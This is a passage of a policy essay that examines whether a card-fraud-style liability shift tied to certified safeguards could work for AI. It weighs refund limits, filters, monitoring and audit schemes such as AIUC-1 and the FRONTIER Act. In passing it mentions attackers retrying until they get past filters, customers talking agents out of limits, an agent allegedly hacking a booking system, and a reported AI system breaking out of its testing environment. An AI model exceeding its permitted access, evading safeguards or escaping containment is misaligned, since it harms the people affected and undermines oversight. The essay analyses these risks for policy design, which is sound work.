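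Across all types of fraud, including online fraud, issuers bore 58 per cent of losses in 2015, merchants 39 per cent and cardholders 3 per cent. By 2023 the issuers' share had fallen to 28.3 per cent, while the merchants' share had risen to 49.9 per cent and the cardholders' to 21.8 per cent. The liability shift did not cause all of this change. The Federal Reserve attributes the growth in the merchants' share largely to online shopping, where merchants already bore most of the fraud. The issuers' share of counterfeit fraud, which is a better measure of the liability shift's effect, fell by more than two-thirds.

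In 2021, cardholders lost a surprising 2.5 basis points to in-person fraud on signature networks, compared with 7.9 for merchants and 4.3 for issuers. The shift was supposed to move losses between banks and shops, and the Kansas City Fed study found no change between 2011 and 2021 in the laws or network rules that protect customers. The study excludes prepaid cards, so they do not explain the cardholders' losses.

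The study doesn't identify the cause. Customers may have become slower to report fraud, or banks may have become stricter about refunds. Slow reporting weakens customers' legal protection on debit cards. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50. After that the limit is $500, and there may be no limit on later losses if the customer doesn't report a fraudulent charge within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. If banks did become stricter, part of the loss went to customers, the only party that could neither buy new terminals nor redesign the cards.

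### Where the fraud went

A thief who can no longer use copied cards in shops might turn to using stolen card numbers online. This happened in many of the countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, where online fraud rates rose sharply immediately afterwards. The same thing seemed at first to happen in the United States. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person fraud fell by about $770 million between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

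But online debit fraud was already rising before the shift. In a second study, from May 2025, Hayashi calculated that the rate on signature networks rose from 14.3 basis points of online spending in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 over the two after that. The same method gives about 19 basis points in 2021 and 20 in 2023, so the rate climbed gradually, without the surge seen abroad. On PIN networks, which were only beginning to handle online purchases, the rate jumped from 2.1 to 8.5 basis points before the shift and rose much more slowly afterwards.

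Card network figures that Hayashi and colleagues cite show a sharper rise in online fraud than the large banks' data. The rate on debit cards went from 14.7 to 17.8 basis points between 2015 and 2016, a bigger increase in one year than the banks' data show in two, and the rate on credit cards jumped by a similar amount. It is therefore reasonably well established that online fraud did not surge on ordinary debit cards over several years, but much less so for credit cards.

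Hayashi suggests two reasons why online fraud rose more slowly in America. The first is that by 2015, American banks and merchants already had fairly advanced tools for catching it, which countries that switched a decade earlier had lacked. Until recently, the American online fraud rate was lower than the rates in Australia and France. The second is that thieves had little need to move online, because data skimmed from magnetic stripes and stolen cards without PINs still worked in shops. If that is right, the lack of displacement partly reflects how much in-person fraud the chips failed to stop.

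Fraud may also have moved between shops. Merchants' fraud losses at fuel stations rose from 1.31 to 5.28 basis points after October 2015, although the deadline for pumps was still years away. Hayashi and colleagues infer that fraud itself increased there, as thieves used the magnetic stripe while they could. But their category combines pump sales with other sales at service stations. The 2015 deadline applied to sales at the counter inside, so some of the increase may be losses that issuers passed on to merchants under the new rule.

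### What is missing without a control group

The shift took effect on the same date for every merchant in the country, except at fuel pumps and cash machines. No group of similar shops kept the old rule, so nobody can observe how much counterfeit fraud there would have been without the shift. It might have become much worse. The Federal Reserve estimates that total fraud losses on debit and prepaid cards grew by 44 per cent between 2013 and 2015. If counterfeit fraud would otherwise have kept growing nearly as fast, a flat rate on signature networks would mean that a lot of fraud was prevented. But many banks and merchants may have bought chips even without the rule, in which case the rule accounts for less of whatever fraud the chips prevented.

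Fuel stations, whose pumps had a later deadline, are a poor control group for measuring the shift's effect on fraud. If thieves moved from grocery stores to fuel pumps, fraud would fall at the stores and rise at the pumps, and comparing the two would exaggerate the shift's benefit even if total fraud had not changed. The same problem affects any comparison between merchants that upgraded and merchants that didn't.

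Foreign comparisons have a different weakness. France's very low counterfeit rate in 2021 reflects fifteen years of using both chips and PINs, as well as any effect of its liability rules.

The figures on adoption and the division of losses are stronger evidence than the fraud figures, because the rule acted on them directly and the changes were very large. If an AI rule started at different times for different products or places, researchers could compare those it covered with those it did not yet cover. They would also need to count the harm everywhere, including at firms not yet covered, since some of it might move there.

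## Why would moving the loss change what a firm installs?

A merchant deciding whether to buy a chip terminal could compare its yearly cost with the losses it would prevent. In the first year of the liability shift, merchants lost about 9 basis points on stripe payments, so a shop that took $1 million a year by stripe could expect to lose $900. Suppose, for illustration, that a terminal costs $600 and lasts five years, or $120 a year. It would save money for a shop that takes more than about $133,000 a year by stripe, because 9 basis points of that is $120. Before October 2015, the issuer bore most of this loss, so the same terminal would have saved the shop very little.

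*A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017), an economic analysis of card security, puts a typical terminal at $500 to $1,000 but cites estimates as high as $1,500. At $1,500 over five years, the break-even point rises to about $333,000 of sales. Chip payments were also slower, averaging 13 seconds in 2016 compared with 6 for a swipe, according to a Wall Street Journal article the paper cites. A shop with $1 million in sales of $25 each takes 40,000 payments, so the extra seven seconds add up to 78 hours a year. If a cashier on $12 an hour could do nothing else in that time, the delay would cost $933, more than the fraud. Cashiers can usually bag the goods while they wait, so the true cost is lower, but it could still exceed the price of the terminal.

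When Wells Fargo surveyed small merchants in July 2015, 29 per cent planned to upgrade and 21 per cent said they never would. Cooper and Zywicki think some of the refusals were sensible, since a corner sandwich shop sells little that a thief with a copied card would want. A mandate would have made that shop buy a terminal, whereas the liability shift left the choice to the merchant, who knew more than the networks about what the shop sold and who bought it.

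### When thieves choose the unprotected shop

Whether a terminal is worth buying also depends on what other merchants do. Suppose ten shops each take $1 million a year in magnetic-stripe payments and lose $900 of it to fraud. If eight of them buy terminals and half of their fraud moves to the other two, each of those two now loses $2,700, or 27 basis points. At that rate, a terminal pays for itself at a shop with more than about $44,000 of sales. Mastercard had warned merchants that fraud could move in this way. A shop that was right to wait in 2015 could have found waiting expensive a year later, although neither the rule nor the price of a terminal had changed.

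The same pressure can lead to wasteful spending. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the problem for burglary in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991). Iron bars on a window may send a burglar to another house, which benefits the householder but not the street as a whole. They may also reduce what a burglar who breaks in anyway has time to take. If every house had bars, burglary would be less profitable and less common, but each householder ignores this because one house's bars hardly affect it. People may therefore spend more or less on visible precautions than they would if they decided together.

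Shavell's measure of social welfare does not count stolen goods as a loss, because the thief now has them. In his model, precautions help society only by reducing the effort that goes into stealing. That measure fits AI harm badly, since nobody gains what an injured person loses. It makes more sense to ask what potential victims would choose together.

Shavell contrasts the bars with a safe, which doesn't divert burglars to other houses because they can't see it from outside. Many AI safeguards are like the safe, because an attacker finds out about them only by trying to get past them. A public certificate would make them more like the bars. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could look for an uncertified model, which would increase the expected liability of firms without certificates but might not reduce the number of attacks. Accidental harm wouldn't shift between firms in this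 way. Nobody seeks out a medical chatbot because it recommends the wrong dose, so a firm that was slow to fix this problem would not have more accidents because other firms had fixed it.

### The same sum for any safeguard

Six quantities extend the merchant's sum to other safeguards:

- C is what the safeguard costs each year, including any delay or inconvenience.
- h0 is the yearly chance of harm without the safeguard, and h1 is the chance with it.
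- L is the loss if the harm happens.
- q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the firm and claims for it.
- s is the share of the claim that the firm can pay.

The safeguard is worthwhile for society if its cost, C, is less than the harm it prevents, (h0 − h1) × L. Under strict liability, installing it saves the firm only its share of the harm prevented, so the firm installs it if C is below q × s × (h0 − h1) × L. If installing the safeguard frees the firm from all liability, the firm saves everything it would otherwise have expected to pay, so it installs the safeguard if C is below q × s × h0 × L.

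The table shows the most it is worth paying each year for a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

| | Every loss claimed and paid (q × s = 1) | One-fifth of losses claimed and paid (q × s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Value to society | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Value to a firm that escapes all liability by installing | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Value to a firm under strict liability | $10,000 | $2,000 |

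When victims recover every loss, a firm that can escape liability by installing a safeguard will pay $15,000 for one that prevents only $10,000 of harm, because it also sheds liability for the 1 per cent risk that remains. Something similar could happen with chip terminals. A terminal removed nearly all of a merchant's counterfeit losses, but in 2016 the fraud rate on debit cards was still about half as high for chip payments as for stripe payments. If a terminal prevented half the fraud, a shop with $200,000 of sales would avoid $180 of losses by spending $120 on one, but would prevent only $90 of fraud.

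When victims recover only a fifth of their losses, a firm that could escape liability by installing a safeguard would still turn down one that costs $6,000 and prevents $10,000 of harm. Escaping liability would save the firm $4,000, while installing the safeguard under strict liability would save it only $2,000. The saving doubles because the safeguard prevents only half of the harm, and the firm also escapes liability for the other half. If the safeguard prevented nearly all of the harm, the two rules would give the firm almost the same incentive.

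The promise of escaping liability gives exactly the right incentive when q × s equals the proportion of harm that the safeguard prevents, which is one-half in this example. The firm's reward for harm it does not prevent then cancels out the harm it would never have paid for. A legislator could not rely on this coincidence for a whole industry.

One way to correct the shortfall is to tax the harm that nobody claims for. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only for harm that escapes it. Suppose the firm is under strict liability and can pay in full, but only one victim in five claims. The safeguard saves it $2,000 in damages. A yearly tax equal to the unclaimed harm would be $16,000 without the safeguard and $8,000 with it, so installing it would save the firm another $8,000, for a total of $10,000, which is what the safeguard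 is worth to society. However, the government has to estimate h0 and h1 to set the tax, while a court only has to value harm that has already happened.

### Why not order firms to install it?

A mandate avoids the problem of unclaimed harm, because a regulator can fine a firm before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identifies four considerations that should decide between liability and regulation. Liability has the advantage when firms know more than the regulator about their own risks. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims might not sue.

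A second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. This is too much for firms that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those that could cause more.

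Under liability alone, firms that could do more harm generally spend more on care, but all spend too little, because victims may not sue and firms may not have enough money to pay. Liability still did better than the standard when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, and when they had $70,000 and a 65 per cent chance. The standard did better when they had $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance.

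In that last case, adding liability to the standard achieved nothing, because the threat of a lawsuit would have led no firm to spend more than about $80 and the standard already required $86.12. When the chance of a lawsuit was higher, using both worked better than either alone. The regulator could lower the standard to $70 when the chance was 90 per cent, and to $76 when it was 65 per cent, because the more dangerous firms would spend more than that anyway.

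Under an AI liability shift, the outside body would decide what the safeguard had to do, and each firm would decide whether it was worth buying. A firm whose research tool has twenty users could then make a different choice from one whose customer-service agent has twenty million, under the same standard. A uniform mandate would not allow this.

However, the firm would be relying on its own estimate of the risk. Shavell extends the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't, and finds that liability works badly when firms greatly underestimate it. In the earlier example, a firm that put the yearly chance of harm at 0.4 per cent instead of 2 per cent would pay at most $4,000 to escape liability, even if it expected every victim to claim. A well-informed firm would pay the same amount if victims recovered only a fifth of their losses. For a new AI system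 with little history of accidents, an error of that size seems quite possible.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Moving a loss helps only if the party that now bears it can reduce it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a shop can prevent $900 of fraud with a $120 terminal, while issuers would have to spend $400 on calls to customers to prevent the same fraud. The shop will buy the terminal if it bears the loss. If the issuers bear the loss, they will spend the $400. They could in theory pay the shop to buy a terminal instead, but the shop takes cards from thousands of issuers, and each would prefer that another one paid.

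Negligence law usually requires a court to compare these costs. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) propose that the court instead answer an easier question, which is who was better placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That party would bear the loss even if its choice was reasonable. The card rule similarly left merchants to work out whether a chip terminal was worthwhile, but it did not reduce the liability of a merchant who found a cheaper precaution.

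For AI, this reasoning often favours making firms bear the loss. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that autonomous systems move control from owners and users to producers, which may justify moving responsibility too. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly rejects could have done very little to prevent the mistake. But a customer who gives a shopping agent a credit card with no spending limit could easily have prevented a large loss by setting one. A rule that always made the firm pay would weaken the customer's reason to do so.

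No single party could prevent counterfeit card fraud most cheaply, because the chip needed both a card and a terminal. Cooper and Zywicki therefore treat it as a problem of joint care. The best combination of precautions minimizes the total of fraud losses, the cost of precautions in shops and the cost of precautions by networks and issuers, such as software that flags unusual purchases. At that point, the last dollar spent on each precaution prevents one dollar of fraud. In their simulation, the system uses equal amounts of shop and network precautions when the two cost the same. If network precautions cost a quarter as much as shop precautions, it uses four times as much of them, and fraud losses fall by more than a quarter.

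This may explain why Britain adopted chips so much earlier. Telecommunications there were expensive, and issuers often did not check a payment until hours or days after the sale, so shops needed a way to verify the card on the spot. American issuers could check payments within seconds over cheap, reliable lines, so chips were less urgent until counterfeit fraud began to rise quickly.

Cooper and Zywicki describe the 2015 rule as strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence: the issuer pays for counterfeit fraud unless the merchant failed to install a chip terminal. The merchant therefore has a reason to install one if the expected fraud justifies it. The issuer still pays for counterfeit fraud at shops with terminals, so it has a reason to issue chip cards and keep improving its own checks. An issuer could become careless if it expected most shops to lack terminals, since it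 could pass the losses to them. Cooper and Zywicki think this danger is small, because customers use their cards at many shops and more fraud would persuade more merchants to upgrade.

Their defence of the networks' choices is less convincing. They assume, as an approximation, that a network picks the precautions that are best for all its users. They also argue that PINs were not worth adding, since lost and stolen cards accounted for only about 9 per cent of fraud losses and adding PINs would have cost banks and merchants more than $7 billion. By 2021, however, the rate of lost-or-stolen fraud on signature debit networks had almost tripled. PINs might still not have been worth $7 billion, but a calculation based on the earlier fraud figures could not settle whether they were.

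### What happens after certification

The main weakness of a liability shift is that if certification frees a firm from liability, the firm gains nothing by preventing the harm that remains after it installs the safeguard. In the card system, the issuer bore the remaining loss, so it had a reason to prevent fraud, and it could refuse suspicious payments. A stranger injured by an AI system and left to bear the loss would usually have no comparable way to reduce it.

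Suppose the firm in the earlier example has installed its safeguard, which leaves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Having staff review the system's riskiest actions would cost another $800 a year and halve the remaining chance, preventing $5,000 of expected harm a year. A firm with no remaining liability would save nothing by paying for the review, so it might well decide not to.

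The firm would also have too little reason to limit how widely it used the system. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a party that can avoid liability by taking due care will tend to do too much of a risky activity, because it does not pay for the accidents that still happen. If one more installation of the certified system earned the firm $3,000 a year after costs and carried the same 1 per cent risk, the firm would go ahead even though the expected harm was $10,000. Unless customers gained at least $7,000 more than they paid, society would be worse off. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article on the Learned Hand test, also faults negligence law for letting careful firms leave the remaining risk to others.

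One solution is to keep some liability in place after certification. Shavell pointed out in 1983 that meeting a safety regulation does not generally make a firm immune from lawsuits. Likewise, under an AI liability shift without a safe harbour, a certified firm would still face claims under ordinary law.

Whether this is enough depends on how often victims recover their losses. Suppose ordinary law makes a certified firm liable, on average, for a quarter of the remaining harm. If victims claim for every loss and the firm can pay, the $800 staff review saves it $1,250, so it pays for the review. The most it would pay for the original safeguard also falls from $20,000 to $17,500, which reduces the overspending.

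If q × s is only 0.2, the review saves the firm $250, less than the $800 it costs, so the firm does not pay for it. The firm would also spend at most $3,500 on the original safeguard, down from $4,000, although the safeguard is worth $10,000 to society. Making the firm strictly liable for all of the remaining harm would raise the saving from the review to $1,000, which is more than its cost. But certification would then bring no legal protection, and the firm would spend at most $2,000 on the original safeguard. When victims recover so little, more liability after certification encourages further care but weakens the reason to get certified.

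The one-quarter figure may also be too high. In a negligence case, the firm would offer its certificate as evidence that it was careful. If judges usually accepted this, certified firms would rarely pay, and the rule would work much like a safe harbour even if the legislature had not created one. A court could avoid that by treating the certificate as evidence only about the certified safeguard. The firm would still have to explain why it decided against an $800 review that would have prevented $5,000 of harm.

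## What would count as the chip in an AI system?

No AI safeguard yet has all the features that made the chip a workable trigger for liability. Hard limits on what an AI agent can do, such as a spending cap that the payment system enforces, come closest. Filters, monitoring and human review may matter more for safety, but a firm can have any of them in place and still get very little protection.

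The chip was easy to use in a liability rule for four reasons. It addressed one defined type of fraud, a terminal either had a working chip reader or didn't, each approval request recorded whether it did, and a single body, EMVCo, maintained the standard.

These features concern how easily someone can check a safeguard, not how well it works. Chips left a good deal of fraud in place, but the networks could still apply the rule. An AI safeguard could also be easy to verify but not worth buying.

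### Six candidates

| Safeguard | Easy to verify | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what an agent may do | Whether the system refuses an action over the limit | Where to set the limit |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whether a filter checks every message | How much harm it stops, and how much harmless use it blocks |
| Human approval of high-stakes actions | Who approved an action, and when | Whether that person understood it |
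| Monitoring | Whether a monitor is running, and on how much of the activity | What it notices, and how quickly anyone responds |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone altered an entry later | Whether the entry was true to begin with |
| Age checks | Whether a user passed, and by what method | How often the method gets the age wrong |

Suppose an airline lets an AI customer-service agent give refunds of up to $200. If the airline's payment system refuses anything larger, an inspector can test the limit by asking for $201, and the system keeps a record of every refund. The standard would have to specify that the payment system enforces the limit, because a persistent customer may talk the agent out of a limit that is only written in its instructions. The standard would also need a daily cap on total refunds. Otherwise the agent could give 500 refunds of $199 in a day and lose the airline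 $99,500 without breaking the rule.

Limits are harder to write for an agent that works across the open web, like the one that allegedly hacked the fitness studio's booking system. Such an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and nobody can list in advance everything it shouldn't do. Limits can also fail. In July 2026, when US Representative Erin Houchin and other representatives introduced an AI bill, she said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

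A filter is a program, often a second AI model, that scans what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The firm chooses how strict the filter is. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones arrive in a week. At one setting, the filter stops 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so 50 harmful requests get through and 1,000 harmless ones are blocked. At a stricter setting, it stops 99 per cent and wrongly blocks 5 per cent, so 10 harmful requests get through and 5,000 harmless ones are blocked. A firm that is losing customers has a reason to loosen its filter, and it would still count as having one.

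Attackers can try again after a failure, so a filter that stops 95 per cent of attempts will stop fewer than 95 per cent of attackers. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes ten has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through, and someone who makes fifty has about a 92 per cent chance. Attackers also learn from their failures, though firms can ban accounts that make repeated attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, although this took its experts much longer on some newer models. If the rule recognised only unbeatable safeguards, no developer would have one that qualified.

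Human approval leaves an excellent record, with a name, a time and a decision for each action. But a reviewer who clears 400 requests an hour has nine seconds for each and may approve them all. An outside body could measure attention by planting requests that the reviewer should refuse and counting how many get through. The standard would also have to list the high-stakes actions. "Paying more than $1,000" is easy to apply, whereas "actions that could cause serious harm" would bring back the arguments about reasonable care that the trigger was meant to avoid.

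Monitoring has a similar problem, since a firm that checks one conversation in a hundred can truthfully claim to monitor its system. Monitoring also tends to catch harm after it has started. If an agent makes $500 of wrong payments an hour for 40 hours, and a proper monitor would have stopped it after two hours, the missing monitor accounts for $19,000 of the $20,000 loss.

A tamper-evident log stores each entry with a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest code, or the firm could rewrite the whole log and recalculate the codes. Such a log is easy to verify, but it prevents very little harm by itself, so it makes a poor trigger for shifting liability. It is more useful as a record, like the data in a card payment, of whether the filter was on or who approved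 the refund. A liability rule could treat a safeguard as missing if the firm has no log to show that it was running. The log can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, the same weakness that let merchants claim chip readers they didn't have.

Age checks are a promising candidate for the chip because they give a yes or no for each user. But the term covers both typing in a date of birth and showing a passport, so the standard would have to list acceptable methods. Software that estimates age from a face also needs a cut-off. If a service admits anyone who looks 18, it will let in many 17-year-olds. A cut-off of 21 would let in fewer of them but require more adults to show a passport. A child using a parent's account may pass any of these checks, much as a thief with a stolen card gets past the chip.

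### What a certificate could attest

The certificate for a chip terminal showed that a component was present and could process chip payments. A certificate for an AI refund limit could likewise show that the limit is present and works. For most other safeguards, a certificate that showed only this much would give firms credit for very weak versions.

Other certificates attest that a firm followed a process. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is the best-known example. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and reviews its decisions. Accredited bodies can certify a firm against it, but as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it targets the management system rather than the behaviour of an agent. Two airlines could both hold the certificate even if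 only one caps refunds.

Process requirements are also easy to satisfy on paper. California requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with a cursory description of its practices, while its competitors typically publish much more. If a document like that shifted liability, xAI would get the same protection as a firm that had done far more.

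A certificate could instead attest that a system reached a measured level of protection. This is closest to what potential victims care about, but it takes a lot of testing. If a filter stops all 300 attacks in a random sample, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 1 per cent of attacks of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attacks without a failure. Neither result would cover kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

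The most workable certificate for a liability shift would probably combine a measured level of performance with a check that the safeguard was present. An outside body would test a particular version of the filter at a particular setting. After an accident, a court could check the log to see whether that version and setting had been running. The difficult judgement about how good the filter needs to be would be made before the harm, leaving the court with a question close to the yes-or-no one that the card networks asked about terminals.

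AI has no equivalent of EMVCo to set those levels. In the European Union, harmonised standards are meant to fill part of that role. The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, meets the requirements covered by any harmonised standard it follows. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025. The presumption also concerns compliance with the Act and does not determine who pays an injured person.

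A private standard called AIUC-1 has moved faster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The controls cover several of the candidates above. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes audit trails, logging and human oversight. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page from a project that offers tests for firms preparing for certification, describes input filtering and restrictions on unsafe actions. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says the scheme combines adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent, with an audit of the firm's policies and controls, which BSI carries out.

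An AIUC-1 certificate therefore attests to different things for different controls. Zeltser warns that some of the controls on safety and society rest on judgement, and that a vendor can meet them with documents alone. A court applying a liability shift would have to look beyond the certificate to find out whether anyone had tested the safeguard at issue. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. An airline could certify the agent that answers questions about baggage and leave out the one that gives refunds.

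arc42 cautions that AIUC-1 is the commercial initiative of one small company. Private ownership need not be fatal, since the big card brands owned the chip standard. But those brands also wrote the rules that banks and shops had accepted, and AIUC has no such hold over AI firms or the people their products might harm.

### Licensing the certifiers

Any rule that relies on certificates has to decide whose certificates count. One detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Houchin was supporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led its introduction on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By late August it had not reached markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. One cosponsor, Suhas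 Subramanyam, was then pressing for a markup in September and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers' risks and safeguards. Developers would need one only if, over the previous three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The IVO would assess only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.

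An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would deal with weaknesses it found, and how its methods would keep pace with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would issue the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

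Even an honest IVO could lose its licence. This would happen if models it had verified fell short of acceptable protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. It would also happen if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, even if it had followed its plan. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which might expose a bad IVO before a disaster.

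The bill also deals with the kind of backlog that left merchants waiting for terminal certification in 2015. Developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. Government auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs to meet demand.

The IVO's decision, however, is closer to the Learned Hand test than to checking whether a terminal can read chips. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could weigh the benefits and risk differently, and the same safeguards could be acceptable on a very useful model but inadequate on a less useful one. A liability shift could borrow the licensing system, but it would need a more specific list of safeguards for the IVOs to check.

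The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* in 2026. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases also wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions. Bullock had found that an earlier draft did not make clear what would happen if a developer's protections proved inadequate.

The House bill partly fills this gap. A developer would have 14 days to describe its response to an IVO's report, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill sets no specific fine for refusing to fix a serious weakness whose risk is not yet imminent, and it leaves the question of when a fix is compulsory to regulations. A liability shift could add a consequence by making a developer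 pay if it rejected a recommended safeguard and the harm followed.

### What the bill does about liability

The FRONTIER Act does not contain a liability shift. A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the money would go to the government rather than to anyone the model harmed. A good IVO report would give the developer neither a safe harbour nor a presumption in its favour. The bill preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims could continue.

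A state that wanted its own liability shift for catastrophic harm might have more trouble. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists as transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. A state rule that made uncertified developers pay for harm would not require certification, but a developer could argue that it imposed an obligation in practice. It is hard to predict how a court would rule.

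Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its obligations under the bill could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. There is a reasonable case for some protection, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any firm small enough to specialise in this work. But the IVO's main reason to be careful would then be the risk of losing its licence. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 200, an IVO could wrongly approve a developer for ten years and face only about a 5 per cent chance that a catastrophe would expose the mistake. A lot would depend on how often the Under Secretary checked its work.

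### When the model changes

A chip terminal's function changes little from year to year. Developers update AI models far more often, and customers may fine-tune them by training them further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it to. A limit outside the model is more durable. The airline's payment system will reject a $201 refund whichever model requests it, so the system's certificate could remain valid after an update that would make a test of the model's own behaviour worthless.

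Suppose an outside body certifies an agent on 1 January and the developer updates the model on 1 March. The agent harms someone on 15 March, and a retest on 1 April finds that the safeguard no longer works. If the certificate remains valid until the outside body withdraws it, the firm is treated as having a working safeguard throughout March, when it didn't have one. If the certificate lapses with every update, a firm that fixes a security hole loses its protection from liability, so it may delay the fix.

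The FRONTIER Act requires a new report at least every six months. An IVO must also report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding is no longer valid. That deadline runs from the determination, not from the change to the model, so in the example a report could be due on 8 April, more than three weeks after the harm. The Under Secretary could order an assessment after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Retraining a model without changing how customers use it might not fit that definition, although the IVO could still report on it.

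A liability shift could tie the certificate to a version and let the firm extend it by rerunning the same tests after each update. The firm would log the results, and the outside body would later repeat a sample of the tests. If the firm skipped the tests or misreported them, the rule would treat the safeguard as missing from the date of the update. Security fixes could then go out quickly. The certificate would also need an expiry date, because attackers can find a new method even when the product hasn't changed.

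Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can modify it and remove its safeguards, so a certificate for the original can't sensibly cover modified copies. The bill's emergency orders, by contrast, would by default cover any model fine-tuned from the one in the order.

### Buying the certificate rather than the safety

If a certificate shifts a loss of millions to someone else, firms will look for the cheapest way to get one. Bullock describes how this could weaken a new Illinois law under which AI companies pay their own auditors. Auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and little except the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring one that approved everything. Zeltser sees the same danger in AIUC-1, where the vendor chooses its auditor and auditing firms compete for repeat business.

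Bullock proposes federal licensing, with rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards for assessments. This should help, since the risk of losing a licence gives an auditor a reason not to favour the customer who pays it. But under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still pick their own IVOs. A regulator could assign an IVO to each developer instead. That would remove the reason to please the customer, but it would also stop developers from choosing the IVO that best understood their systems.

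Firms can also prepare for the test. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* offers 209 security tests that a firm can run before the official assessment. If those tests reveal real weaknesses, preparing for them makes the agent safer. But a firm may block only the attacks it expects and leave the agent open to similar ones. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them often, but then the firm can't know exactly what it must do to pass, and certainty was one of the attractions of a liability shift.

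AIUC has a more unusual conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents.

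The reply has some merit, because a rating agency did not have to cover the losses when a bond failed. But AIUC would bear only the losses that its policies cover and that someone claims. A liability shift would also weaken the founders' argument, because an insurer could reduce the claims it might have to pay by certifying its own customer. A legislature could refuse to recognise certificates from a firm's own insurer, but it would then lose whatever strictness comes from the certifier being exposed to losses.

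## Which laws and bills already tie AI liability to safeguards?

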